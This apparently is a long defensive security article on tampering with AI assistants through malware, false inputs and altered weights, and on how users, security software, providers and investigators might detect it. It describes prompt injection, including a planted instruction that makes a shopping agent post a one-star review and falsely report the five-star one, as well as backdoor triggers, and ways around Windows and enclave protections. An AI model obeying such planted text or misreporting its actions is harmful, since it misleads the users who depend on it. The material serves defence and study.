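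Criminals have used this method on bank customers. Krebs on Security (2011) describes malware in Germany that showed a large incoming transfer that never happened. A message said that the money had arrived by mistake and that the account would stay frozen until the customer sent it back. Virus Bulletin's *Banking malware tells user to 'refund' money* points out that the victim makes this transfer voluntarily. Confirming the transfer on a phone would not have helped, because the bank would have shown the payment the customer intended to make.

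Now suppose the malware changes only the payment request. The assistant's reply shows 4471, but the payment form contains 9026. The user might notice the mismatch on the screen, so a cautious attacker would also falsify the form's display. The message on her phone shows 9026 in either case. If she compares it with the 4471 in the assistant's reply, she will refuse the payment.

The result therefore depends on what she compares the message with.

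| What the malware changes | What she compares the phone's 9026 with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer on the screen, after which she pays by phone | The answer on the screen, 9026 | She confirms the false payment |
| The payment request | The assistant's reply, 4471 | She sees the mismatch |
| The payment request and the form's display | The form on the screen, 4471 | She sees the mismatch |
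| The payment request and the invoice on her computer | That invoice, 9026 | She confirms the false payment |
| Any of these | The supplier's original email on her phone, 4471 | She sees the mismatch |

Agents make this comparison harder. A customer who typed the account number into an online bank herself might remember it, but a user who delegates the payment may never have read the invoice and has to look the number up when the bank's message arrives. The nearest place to look is the infected computer, where the malware may have altered both the invoice and the assistant's reply.

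A user who sees the correct payment details can still approve the wrong payment. Tatanga, another banking trojan in Germany, told victims that the bank was testing their phones. Help Net Security's *Trojan stealing money in German online banking scam* reports that the bank's text message showed the true amount and destination, but the altered web page said that the data was experimental and that no money would leave the account. According to Klein (2012), the page also threatened to lock the account of anyone who did not enter the code, and the malware falsified the balance afterwards. Siebert likewise says in his talk that codes sent by text message can reveal hidden transfers only if the user checks the details, and he concludes that "human verification fails". Some criminals also infected the victim's phone, so it was no longer an independent check.

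The same problem affects hardware wallets, small devices that approve cryptocurrency transactions. In February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer. The web page of Safe{Wallet}, the service they used, showed the correct details but sent different data to the hardware wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, the last person to sign, said he had not checked the details on the hardware wallet's screen.

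The Bybit theft did not require malware on the computers of Bybit's staff. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* says the attackers injected code into Safe{Wallet}'s web interface, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* traces the attack to a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. An earlier theft from Radiant Capital is closer to the invoice case because, according to CertiK, malware on several developers' own computers made the wallet page show legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to the hardware wallet.

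A separate device also has to show details that a person can understand. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) warns that people who sign transactions "blind" cannot see what they are approving. It recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a second, secure computer and comparing it in full with the one on the hardware wallet. An exchange moving large sums can reasonably do this, but few people would do it to pay an invoice of 1,840 euros.

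Much of what an AI program does has no equivalent of the bank's message. The details of a payment are an amount and an account number, which fit in a text message. Gühring already doubted that a second channel could protect services that people use to look up information, because users would have to check far more data. A summary of a contract has the same problem. An agent can also delete a file without involving any outside organisation that could ask the user for confirmation, so a prompt on the infected computer may be the only check.

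### One false sentence with two possible causes

Suppose an attacker makes the chat windows on two computers show the sentence "The supplier's account ends in 9026." He changes a local model's weights on one computer and only the display on the other. The user reads the same sentence either way, so the method doesn't affect her decision about whether to pay, and she may lose the same amount of money. The method does affect the resources the attack requires, how long it lasts, what else it alters and what an investigator can find out later.

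Changing the display takes less work at first, because the malware only has to find one number and replace it, without training or a copy of the model. Keeping up the deception is harder. If the malware shows 9026 in place of the model's 4471, the model's context still contains 4471, so the model may answer no if the user types "Is 9026 definitely right?" To prevent this, the malware has to change 9026 back to 4471 in the question before it reaches the model, and then change the reply. An update to the chat program may also break the method. Altering the weights takes more preparation, but the model then produces 9026 itself and the conversation stays consistent.

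The false display normally lasts only while the malware is running, though a browser extension's can last slightly longer. Chromium's FAQ says that after a user removes an extension, its scripts may keep running on an open page until she leaves or reloads it, and its changes to the site's stored data can last even longer. An altered model file still gives the false answer after someone has removed all the malware.

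Altered weights affect every program that shares the model file. They change the agent's actions as well as its answers, so the payment form would also contain 9026. A false display changes only the windows that the malware alters, so the form would still contain 4471, but it works with any model, including one on a server that the attacker cannot reach.

An investigator could start by comparing the transcript with a photograph of the screen. If the transcript shows 4471 and the photograph shows 9026, something changed the answer after the model produced it. The malware may have edited a transcript on the computer, so a copy on the provider's server is better evidence if there is one. If the transcript also shows 9026, the investigator can run the same model file on a clean computer with the genuine invoice. Altered weights should produce 9026 again, and the file's hash will differ from the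 publisher's. If the clean computer produces 4471, the cause was probably something else, such as a false invoice or a false note in the assistant's memory.

It is usually easier to work out what an attacker wanted when he has changed the display than when he has altered the model's weights. Malware that replaces text needs rules for what to replace, and an analyst who recovers those rules can read them, as Tan did with URLZone's configuration file, but altered weights contain no such rules.

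The two kinds of tampering also need different repairs. Downloading the model again replaces altered weights but does not remove malware that changes the display. Reinstalling the operating system normally removes that malware, but the assistant will answer 9026 again if the owner restores an altered model file from a backup.

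## What it means for tampering to go undetected

Anyone who claims that tampering went undetected has to specify an observer. Tampering is *undetected* by a person or program if the evidence examined so far has not led that observer to conclude that something altered the AI program. For example, if malware shows 9026 on the user's screen while the payment form holds 4471, the user may see nothing wrong, but a copy of the answer on the model provider's server will contain the right number. An investigator could find in an afternoon an attack that the user has missed for a year.

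A user can notice a bad result without detecting the tampering that caused it. URLZone's victims learned that money was missing when their bank refused a payment, but the refusal didn't show that malware had rewritten the bank's pages. The cause is even less clear with AI programs, because models also make mistakes when no one has tampered with them. A user who finds that her assistant entered the wrong account number may reasonably blame the model.

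Researchers also measure stealth against different observers. Costales and colleagues required a patched model to stay accurate on normal inputs, which a user might check by trying a few ordinary examples. Ryu and colleagues counted the people who submitted flawed code. Neither result shows whether security software would have detected the malware.

The table lists the main evidence that each observer could get by looking for it.

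| Observer | False input | Changed settings | Altered weights | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The original document on another device | Unfamiliar entries in the settings | Odd answers on one subject | A mismatch with her phone or another window |
| The AI program | Contradictions within the context | New tool descriptions, which look like any others | Almost none | None, unless the false text returns in a later turn |
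| Security software on the computer | Edits to documents and notes | Edits to settings files | A changed model file, or writes to another program's memory | A new browser extension, or code added to a running program |
| A provider or employer | The text of requests that reach its server | Connections to unfamiliar servers | Usually none if the model runs locally | Its own copy of the answer |
| An investigator | Backups, and text saved from documents | The settings files and their dates | The model file, for comparison with the publisher's | A transcript, for comparison with a photograph of the screen |

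### The user

Tests of prompt injection show that a user can learn little from an agent's own account of its work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which one judge checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action and another checked whether its reply revealed anything suspicious. In one example, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker had planted text instructing the assistant to post a one-star review and report that it had posted the five-star one. The user would have to check the posted review to discover the change.

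The second judge examined the reply, so the competition did not measure what people would notice in practice. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests agents with hostile text on the screen, assumes that the user has left the agent unattended, but concedes that she might see the text and intervene. Malware that edits settings leaves less for the user to see. According to Tenable, a developer who opens a settings file altered by Mini Shai-Hulud finds a valid file containing a plausible-looking command.

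### The AI program

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested whether models remark on changes to their own words. While each of 19 open models answered simple factual questions, his program replaced every "the" in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

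A jury of three language models, all among the 19 tested, then read the replies. Depending on the model tested, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% explicitly mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% mentioned that a word had been substituted. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually attributed it to something innocent, such as a typing error, a mistake in the user's question or, in one case, an attempt to be playful.

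The swaps did change the probabilities that the models gave to later tokens. Cetoli measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, over the eight tokens after each swap. It rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the tokens after a swap were about 1.7 times less probable on average than those in an untouched answer. A separate program could in principle watch for such rises and raise an alarm.

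A user would notice an assistant that kept writing "scarf", so this kind of tampering doesn't suit an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Replacing account number 4471 with 9026 would be harder to notice because both are equally plausible, and it would probably disturb the model much less. If malware changes an answer after the model has finished, the model also can't react to the change until the next turn.

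Warning models about tampering helps them detect it only slightly. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of a set of written reasoning steps from four open models and asked the models which steps had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did modestly better than that, often by a margin that was not statistically significant, even when the researchers had deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

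In a further test, the researchers told the models that one step had changed and asked which one. The models located an irrelevant added step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a missing or reworded step in only a few per cent. Napa and colleagues cite earlier informal work in which models flagged edits more often when the edits contradicted instructions or affected a decision, so a model may be more likely to notice a planted note that disagrees with an invoice.

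A model is even less likely to detect changes to its weights, since it has no copy of the originals to compare them with. In the closest experiments, researchers change the numbers that a model computes between its layers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) finds no evidence that models' reports track such changes, while *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training can make small models detect them reliably. Such training would help little against malware that can replace the trained model.

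All these results come from open models, and most of Cetoli's were small enough to run on one graphics card. The strongest commercial models might do better. Still, an AI program's report of no tampering is very weak evidence that none occurred.

### Security software and AI settings files

Security software on the same computer can record which program changed a file, started another program or contacted a server. With AI programs, however, it has difficulty telling an attacker's changes from ordinary ones, which is why only two of the 14 SANDWORM_MODE behaviours that CrowdStrike investigated led to alerts for customers. The successful detection rules checked both which program started an action and whether the action involved a narrow target that few legitimate programs touch. Rules for behaviour such as publishing packages, deleting files or checking for local AI models failed.

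The worm also waited 48 to 96 hours before starting its harmful behaviour. By then, security software may no longer have its record of the package's installation, in which case it can't connect the two.

CrowdStrike's figures count kinds of behaviour, not the share of infected computers on which the software would raise an alarm. That share could be high, because one reliable alert may be enough to expose the whole worm, or low if the next worm avoids those two behaviours.

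CrowdStrike recommends that organisations first learn what is normal: which tool servers their developers install, how often assistants write to their own settings, and how programs use the access keys for AI models. Tenable advises companies to treat AI settings files as code. In a shared project, a second person should approve every change to them, and an automated check should record each file's hash and stop any AI-assisted task if the hash changes. Tenable also advises companies to prevent packages from running scripts during installation, and to investigate any file that an AI-based scanner refuses to analyse.

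These measures fit shared projects better than personal settings. Nobody reviews a change that a worm makes in the developer's account, where Mini Shai-Hulud added its hooks. A hash check could cover the settings files there too, but if the reference hashes are in the same account, malware with the user's privileges can replace them along with the settings. Keeping the hashes on another computer, or where only an administrator can change them, would stop that malware but not malware with administrator privileges.

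Neither company reports how often these recommendations catch an altered file. Tenable says there is no widely deployed monitoring for added start-up hooks and no standard for what a safe settings file looks like.

### Checks that run on the infected computer

A common argument says that no check on an infected computer is worth anything:

1. A program that checks the computer gets its information through the kernel.
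2. The malware controls the kernel.
3. Therefore the malware can determine the result of the check, and the result proves nothing.

A program that calculates the hash of a model file reads the file through the kernel. A compromised kernel can give this program the original contents and the AI program altered contents. The hash then matches the publisher's, even though the AI program is running an altered model.

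The second premise is often false. SANDWORM_MODE and the instruction file in the Downloads folder needed only the user's privileges, and malware with only those privileges can't change what the kernel reports, so security software with a kernel component can read the altered files correctly. But the owner usually doesn't know what privileges the malware gained, so she can't assume that the software is reading them correctly.

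The first premise is true of ordinary programs but not of every way of observing the computer. A router can record the computer's network traffic, and the owner can start the computer from clean media, such as a USB stick prepared elsewhere, so that the infected kernel never runs. Enclaves and attestation are meant to provide an exception inside the computer itself.

Malware that can falsify a check may still fail to do so, because its author has to foresee the check, know what result a healthy computer would give, and keep every false result consistent with the others. Cross-view detection exploits this need for consistency by getting the same information in two ways and comparing the results. For example, a tool might list the files in a folder through the usual system functions and again by reading the raw structure of the disk. If a file appears only in the second list, something is probably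 hiding it.

*Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023), a survey of defences against kernel malware, distinguishes two versions of this method. The first compares two views from inside the running system, which is fairly easy, but kernel malware can corrupt both views. The second compares an inside view with an outside one. It is harder to build, but the malware can't reach the outside data.

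Strider GhostBuster, a Microsoft research tool, could do the second kind. According to *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016), it compared a scan from inside the infected system with one made after starting a clean version of the operating system. In *Rootkit Detection Using a Cross-View Clean Boot Method* (2013), Flatley built and evaluated a similar system with two partitions on one disk, one of them possibly infected. Any file that the malware hides will appear as a difference between the two scans. The malware can avoid this by leaving its files visible, but an ordinary scan could then find them.

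The same comparison works for the model file. If its hash is correct inside the running system but wrong from clean media, the kernel is supplying false contents. If both hashes are wrong, someone has changed the file without concealing it. A scan from clean media can't reveal a patch that existed only in memory, because restarting the computer erases it, but it may find the program that applied the patch. Malware in the firmware runs before the clean system and could interfere with it. The 2016 survey adds that the method is hard to implement, and that a difference shows something is hidden but doesn't identify the kind of malware responsible.

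How much a clean result lowers the chance of infection depends on how often the check misses malware. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a computer is infected, and a check always gives a clean result on a healthy one. If the malware evades the check nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of infection only to about 9.1%. If the check runs from clean media and misses the malware one time in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 1.1%. These rates are invented, but the gap would remain with other plausible numbers. Alarms are more trustworthy than clean results, since malware's creators have no reason to make it fake evidence of its presence. A check that runs on an infected computer is therefore useful for the alarms it might raise, but a clean result from it is only weak evidence that the computer is healthy.

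### Providers and employers

A company that controls the network can see which servers an employee's computer contacts and how much data it sends, even if the computer's kernel misreports this. If malware has redirected an assistant, an unfamiliar server may appear in these records. Tenable found that the worm's control server was disguised as one of Anthropic's, so a familiar-looking name isn't enough to show that a server is legitimate. Tenable recommends that companies route AI traffic through their own checkpoint and match it to each developer's access key.

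Network records don't help detect tampering that causes no traffic. A local model with altered weights can enter 9026 in a form without contacting another computer, and changing what the screen displays causes no traffic either.

The provider of a server-based model has better evidence about the answer than about the request. It can use its copy of the answer to prove that the model wrote 4471, but its copy of the request contains whatever the user's computer sent, including any words that malware added. Similarly, the bank has an accurate record of the payment but can't tell that the payment was false.

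### Testing the model with questions

A user who suspects that someone has tampered with her local model might ask it many questions and check the answers. This works well if the model is wrong about most things, but badly if it misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the prompts available to the tester contain the trigger, and the model always misbehaves when the trigger is present. One random prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independently chosen prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 95% chance of finding the trigger requires reducing this probability to 0.05, which takes about 3/*f* tests when *f* is small.

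| Prompts that contain the trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

Running 30,000 tests at ten seconds per answer would take a home computer about three and a half days, and someone would still have to check the answers.

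A secret trigger is harder to detect than the table suggests, because the tester doesn't know *f* and the attacker can make it as small as he likes. *f* also depends on which prompts the tester uses. A supplier's name used as a trigger might appear in none of a million general-knowledge questions but in one of every 20 invoices the user receives. If she tests the model on 59 of her own past invoices, she has a 95% chance of including that supplier. The attacker can respond by adding a second condition, such as an amount above 1,500 euros. If he doesn't need the trigger to occur naturally, he can use a code of eight random letters, one of about 209 billion possibilities, and put it in an invoice when he wants the model to misbehave.

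The tester also has to recognise the wrong answer. She can easily check a false account number against the invoice, but she might not notice a slightly warmer opinion of Coca-Cola. If she recognises only one triggered answer in ten, she needs ten times as many tests. Repeating similar questions doesn't help much, since the formula assumes the prompts are independent.

If a model answers a thousand test prompts correctly, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts like those in the test. But the test provides very little evidence about how the model responds to a prompt that an attacker has chosen. The user also can't rely on a tool that checks incoming inputs for triggers, since Costales and colleagues defeated one such detector.

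### Comparison with a clean copy

The best way for a user to test a model on her own disk is to calculate the file's hash on a clean computer and compare it with the publisher's. Comparing the model's answers is useful when nobody can inspect the file, as with a model on a server, or when the malware may have changed only the copy in memory.

Two untampered copies of a model often give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between a suspect model's answer and a clean copy's doesn't prove tampering. Most programs choose each token partly at random. Even without this randomness, answers can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can vary between graphics cards, between software, and on one server under different loads. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference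 can change which one the program picks, and this changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the same software, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

Their own method removes most of the variation by giving the suspect computer and the clean one the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The clean computer then processes the suspect answer and calculates which token it would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of tokens match when both models are sound. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the clean model scored its own token than the suspect one, and averages these gaps over many tokens.

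With false alarms limited to 1%, it separated models compressed to four-bit weights from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes were hard to detect in one of the three models when the sound copies ran on different hardware, but became detectable again when both computers used the same hardware. One widely used software package gave results so different from the others that the researchers left it out of their main pool of sound copies. The user therefore has to decide how much variation to accept before she can call a result a false alarm.

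Often the tester can't control the seed. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of the answers to test whether a paid service secretly replaces some of them with a cheaper model's. Its program uses a clean copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. It then adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, such as a higher randomness setting, and counts the answers that remain highly unusual. It raises an alarm if there are more of these than clean copies produce under a range of legitimate settings.

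The researchers checked for false alarms on 26 services that appeared to be honest. The highest false alarm rate for any of these services was 6.9% of tests. The next table shows how often a test of 200 requests detected a replacement when users accepted the service's default settings and got long answers.

| Advertised model | Actual source of some answers | Caught at 5% replaced | At 10% | At 25% |
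|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The two rows for Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, show that results depend heavily on how a service runs a model, and that legitimate settings can look like fraud. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that discourage a model from repeating itself out of their range, the method falsely flagged short answers from the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of tests. Another service openly adds instructions to every request, and the method flagged it in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a weakness in a method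 meant to identify models, but it suggests that a similar test might reveal instructions that malware adds to every request.

Two earlier tests did much worse on the same problem, catching none of the 10% replacements after the researchers adjusted the tests to tolerate the same legitimate settings. Standard benchmarks are also a weak test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that compressed models score almost the same on them as the originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test questions and send them to the genuine model.

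These studies concern replaced or badly configured models, and their success rates don't apply to models with a hidden trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test of 200 requests has a 2% chance of including it. The other answers would come from a model nearly identical to the clean one.

A clean copy is much more useful once the user doubts a particular answer. She can give the genuine invoice to the clean model, and if it writes 4471 where her own assistant wrote 9026, the two had different inputs, settings or weights. She has to get the invoice from somewhere the malware can't reach. If she copies an altered invoice from the infected computer, both models will write 9026, and she will wrongly clear the assistant.

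### The investigator

An investigator can avoid a false view from the kernel by removing the disk and reading it on a clean computer. What remains on the disk depends heavily on the AI program. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten prompts through three popular programs for local models on Windows and Linux, shut the computers down normally and searched their disks.

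| Program | What the disk still held |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and all ten answers, with times and the name of the model |
| Ollama | All prompts typed in its command window, but no answers, and no prompts from other programs |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started it, but none from an interactive session |

LM Studio also keeps the text it extracts from uploaded documents. In the invoice case, an investigator could compare this text with the supplier's original to find out whether the assistant had read 4471 or 9026. Ollama keeps a list of the hashes of each model's parts. An investigator could use it to identify exactly which model the user downloaded and check whether the weights on the disk match.

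A saved chat may not show what the model received. Murtuza found that the final formatted prompt in LM Studio can differ from the text in the chat history, and that the program doesn't save that prompt unless the user arranges for it. Malware that added a sentence to the prompt in memory could therefore leave a complete transcript with no sign of the change.

Murtuza's experiments concern a suspect who used a local model and did little to hide it. They don't test whether an investigator would recognise records that malware had altered. Malware with the user's privileges can usually rewrite chat histories. Investigators hash the disks they copy, but a matching hash only shows that the evidence hasn't changed since it was copied. A backup from before the infection, or a record on someone else's server, is harder to falsify.

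Some evidence exists only while the computer is running. A copy of the computer's memory may be the only place to find the prompts from an interactive llama.cpp session, or weights that malware patched after they were loaded. Shutting the computer down protects the owner's files from a worm that may erase them, but it also destroys this evidence. Most owners would sensibly choose to save their files, and may then never learn whether tampering caused the assistant's mistake.

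## Protections that do not depend on the infected operating system

Malware that controls the kernel can defeat any protection that relies on the kernel. Owners can try to keep malware out of the kernel, or rely on something outside the malware's control, such as a security chip, a hypervisor or another computer.

### Which drivers Windows will load

Malware with administrator privileges can enter the Windows kernel by loading a driver. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a feature called kernel Code Integrity first checks that the driver has a signature from an authority Microsoft trusts. Microsoft signs new drivers itself after scanning them for malware, checking who made them and reviewing test results.

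Until 2026, Windows also accepted many drivers signed under an older scheme. Waxman (2026) explains in *Advancing Windows driver security* that outside companies issued signing certificates to driver makers, who had to guard the secret signing keys themselves. This led to theft and abuse, and the scheme gave no assurance that a driver's code was secure. Microsoft ended the scheme in 2021 and all its certificates have expired, but Windows kept trusting some of the drivers. An update in April 2026 removed that trust by default, except for an allow list of reputable drivers still in wide use.

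Windows 11 monitors the computer's drivers for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts before it enforces the new rule. If it detects a driver that the rule would block, it leaves the rule off and starts counting again. A computer with an old scanner that needs such a driver could therefore go without this protection for as long as the owner uses the scanner.

A signature shows who approved a driver, but the driver may still contain a flaw. Microsoft's blocklist can't stop a driver whose flaw only the attacker knows about. Attackers can also bring back flaws that were already patched. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* describes how, in 2024, the security company SafeBreach used the Windows Update process to replace current parts of Windows with older versions. This restored a flaw that let an attacker load unsigned drivers, while the computer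 still appeared fully patched. Microsoft fixed the Windows Update takeover that October and said it was preparing to revoke the outdated files.

### Administrator Protection

Another protection is to stop malware before it gets administrator privileges. The consent prompt in Windows was supposed to do this, but malware has many ways around it. The main weakness is that a user's ordinary programs and administrator programs share one account, including its files and settings, so malware without administrator privileges can change a file or setting that an administrator program will later use. Since Windows 7, some of Microsoft's programs have also received administrator privileges without a prompt, and malware can misuse them.

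Administrator Protection, a new feature of Windows 11, creates a separate, hidden administrator account. When a program needs administrator privileges, the user approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and Windows grants the privileges to that program only until it closes. In *Administrator protection*, Microsoft calls this a security boundary and promises to fix flaws in it, which it does not promise for the old approval prompt. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), who then worked at Microsoft, reports a test of 79 known ways around the old prompt, in which the new feature at least partly blocked 78.

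Before the release, Microsoft asked James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google Project Zero (2026), to examine the design. He found nine ways for malware to gain administrator privileges without a prompt, five of which involved accessibility software. A screen reader has to operate the windows of administrator programs, so Windows gives approved accessibility programs extra rights. It does this without asking because some users couldn't answer a prompt without such software. But these programs still ran in the user's ordinary account, where malware could take them over and use their rights to attack an administrator program.

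Another of the nine problems arose from a combination of five Windows behaviours rather than a single fault. Forshaw had known about some of them for years without finding a practical use for them. Administrator Protection starts a new login session for each approved program, and that session briefly had no record of where the system drive was. Malware could supply a false location, causing the administrator program to load the attacker's code. Microsoft fixed all nine problems.

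Forshaw concludes that the feature improves security if Microsoft eventually turns it on by default. He wishes the company had been bolder, because building on the old prompt brought in nearly 20 years of unfixed bypasses. He expects malware to keep getting administrator privileges by persuading users to approve the prompt. In the Google Project Zero article, he advises never using Windows from an administrator account.

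Microsoft included Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025 and then withdrew it. Forshaw says it was off as of 1 December because of an application compatibility problem, whereas Le Crabe Info's *Windows 11 : la protection de l'administrateur revient* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 23 January 2026. It returned to test versions of Windows in March. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists a further bypass from June that needed only ordinary privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it, and there were no known attacks.

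The feature is now available but off by default. IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren* reports that Microsoft has distributed it to Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 and turns it on in its security baselines, the settings it recommends to organisations. Version 26H2 also includes it, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026). WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that in late October Microsoft fixed a related fault that had kept users without administrator rights from signing in remotely.

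Developers who use AI tools may have a reason to leave it off. As of April 2026, Microsoft advised against using it on computers that need the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many people use to run AI software. It also wouldn't have stopped SANDWORM_MODE from tampering with their AI assistants, because the worm could change the assistants' settings with the user's ordinary privileges.

Smart App Control acts even earlier, by blocking programs that Windows can't establish as safe. Mynavi News reports that users can now turn it on at any time, whereas this used to require a fresh installation of Windows. It should help against fake ChatGPT installers, but probably less against a malicious package that runs inside a developer's genuine tools.

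### Signed model files

A model's publisher can sign it much as a developer signs a driver. The publisher calculates the file's hash and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker who edits the file can't produce a new valid signature without the private key. Unlike a bare hash, the signature can therefore be stored with the file, but the user still needs to get the public key from somewhere the malware can't change it.

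If the AI program checked its model's signature every time it started, it would catch the one-number edit that made an image classifier output "goldfish", or a replacement model trained to write 9026. But the check has to cover everything the program loads. For example, the extra numbers that steered Llama towards Coca-Cola could be in a separate file, and the signature on the main file would still be valid.

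A signature check at startup also can't detect changes made after the model loads. If malware then patches the weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did, the model will misbehave even though the check correctly passed.

The program could also check the weights in memory, say once an hour, but a local check works mainly against malware with fewer privileges than the checker. The checking code is in memory too, and malware that can overwrite the weights can usually overwrite that code so that every check passes. Malware in the kernel can also give the checker false file contents.

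Even a reliable signature check depends on the publisher keeping its private key secret. OpenAI replaced its certificates after the TanStack attack because an attacker with the signing keys could have given their own software a valid OpenAI signature.

### From Secure Boot to attestation

The next protection begins before the operating system does. It has three stages, which people often confuse.

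| Stage | What happens | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The firmware checks the boot loader's signature, and the boot loader checks the kernel's | The computer itself, with keys stored in its firmware |
| Measured boot | Each piece of startup software records the hash of the next in a security chip | Nobody yet |
| Attestation | The security chip signs the recorded values | A verifier on another computer |

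Secure Boot blocks startup software that lacks an acceptable signature. It keeps no evidence that someone could check remotely, and it allows any properly signed version that hasn't been revoked, even one with a known flaw.

Secure Boot relies on certificates that need periodic replacement, and those in many Windows computers began to expire in June 2026. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports that Microsoft was still distributing new ones in November, and that computers without them continue to start and receive ordinary Windows updates.

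Measured boot blocks nothing but keeps a record. The security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module or TPM, contains registers that software can't simply set to a chosen value. Software can only *extend* a register, which works as follows:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

The firmware measures the boot loader, extends a register with the result, and only then starts the boot loader. The boot loader does the same for the kernel. A malicious boot loader can add false measurements, but it can't undo the one the firmware made before starting it. It also can't find a further measurement that would return the register to the healthy value, because that would require breaking the hash function. The registers reset only when the computer restarts.

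For attestation, a verifier such as an employer's server sends the computer a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents malware from replaying an old report. The computer sends back the signed report and its log of what it measured. The verifier checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log to see whether they match, and compares each item in the log with a list of acceptable software.

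If everything matches, the report shows which software started the computer, provided that the firmware making the first measurement was sound. It shows much less about the computer's present state. Suppose the user starts an uninfected computer at eight in the morning and at eleven installs a fake AI assistant containing malware, which gets into the kernel through a flaw in a driver. When the verifier requests a report at noon, the TPM signs the values from eight o'clock, so the signature is genuine and the report is accurate, but it does not reveal the infection.

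The usual startup measurements leave out the AI program, its settings and its weights. An organisation can have the operating system measure programs and files as it opens them, but every update changes the expected values, so someone has to keep the verifier's list current. The agent's memory changes daily, so no publisher can supply a correct hash for it. Once malware controls the kernel, it can leave out later measurements.

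Legitimate changes also cause problems. Windows can have the TPM release the key to an encrypted disk only if the startup measurements match the expected values. @IT reports that the new Secure Boot certificates unexpectedly sent some computers into recovery mode, where the owner must enter a long code to unlock the disk.

Measured boot is very useful against malware that alters the startup software to survive a restart, but it is a poor way to check whether an answer an assistant gives hours after startup is sound.

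### What an enclave can and cannot check

A Windows enclave protects code and data while the computer is running, even from malware in the ordinary kernel, although such malware can stop the enclave from running.

The enclave is part of an ordinary program, called its host, which starts it and passes it data. Developers can easily get this arrangement wrong. Microsoft's *Everything Old Is New Again* warns them that enclave code can't trust anything from its host.

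Its first example is an enclave that keeps a secret and reports its status to the host. The host supplies the memory address where the enclave should write the status. A malicious host can supply an address inside the enclave, where only the enclave can write, so that the enclave overwrites its own data. After a few such calls, the host can control which address the enclave uses for its secret, and then read or change the secret.

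The host may also change a value in its memory after the enclave has checked and accepted it but before the enclave uses it. Developers can avoid this by copying the data into the enclave before checking it. Since March 2025, they have also been able to switch on a rule that prevents an enclave from using the host's memory directly.

Careful programming prevents these attacks, but Microsoft also warns of a problem in the design itself. Any program can load an enclave, and the enclave can't identify the program that loaded it. If an AI company put a payment assistant in an enclave, malware could load a second copy and ask it to pay 9026. The enclave would be genuine and its code intact, but the request would not have come from the user.

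### Windows Recall

Recall is the best-known AI feature on personal computers that uses an enclave. It takes frequent pictures of the screen, extracts the text, and lets users search for things they have seen. It runs on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated processor for AI models. After criticism of the first version, Microsoft postponed Recall, made it optional and redesigned its storage. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) presents the new design as an answer to the security problems of moving AI work onto the PC.

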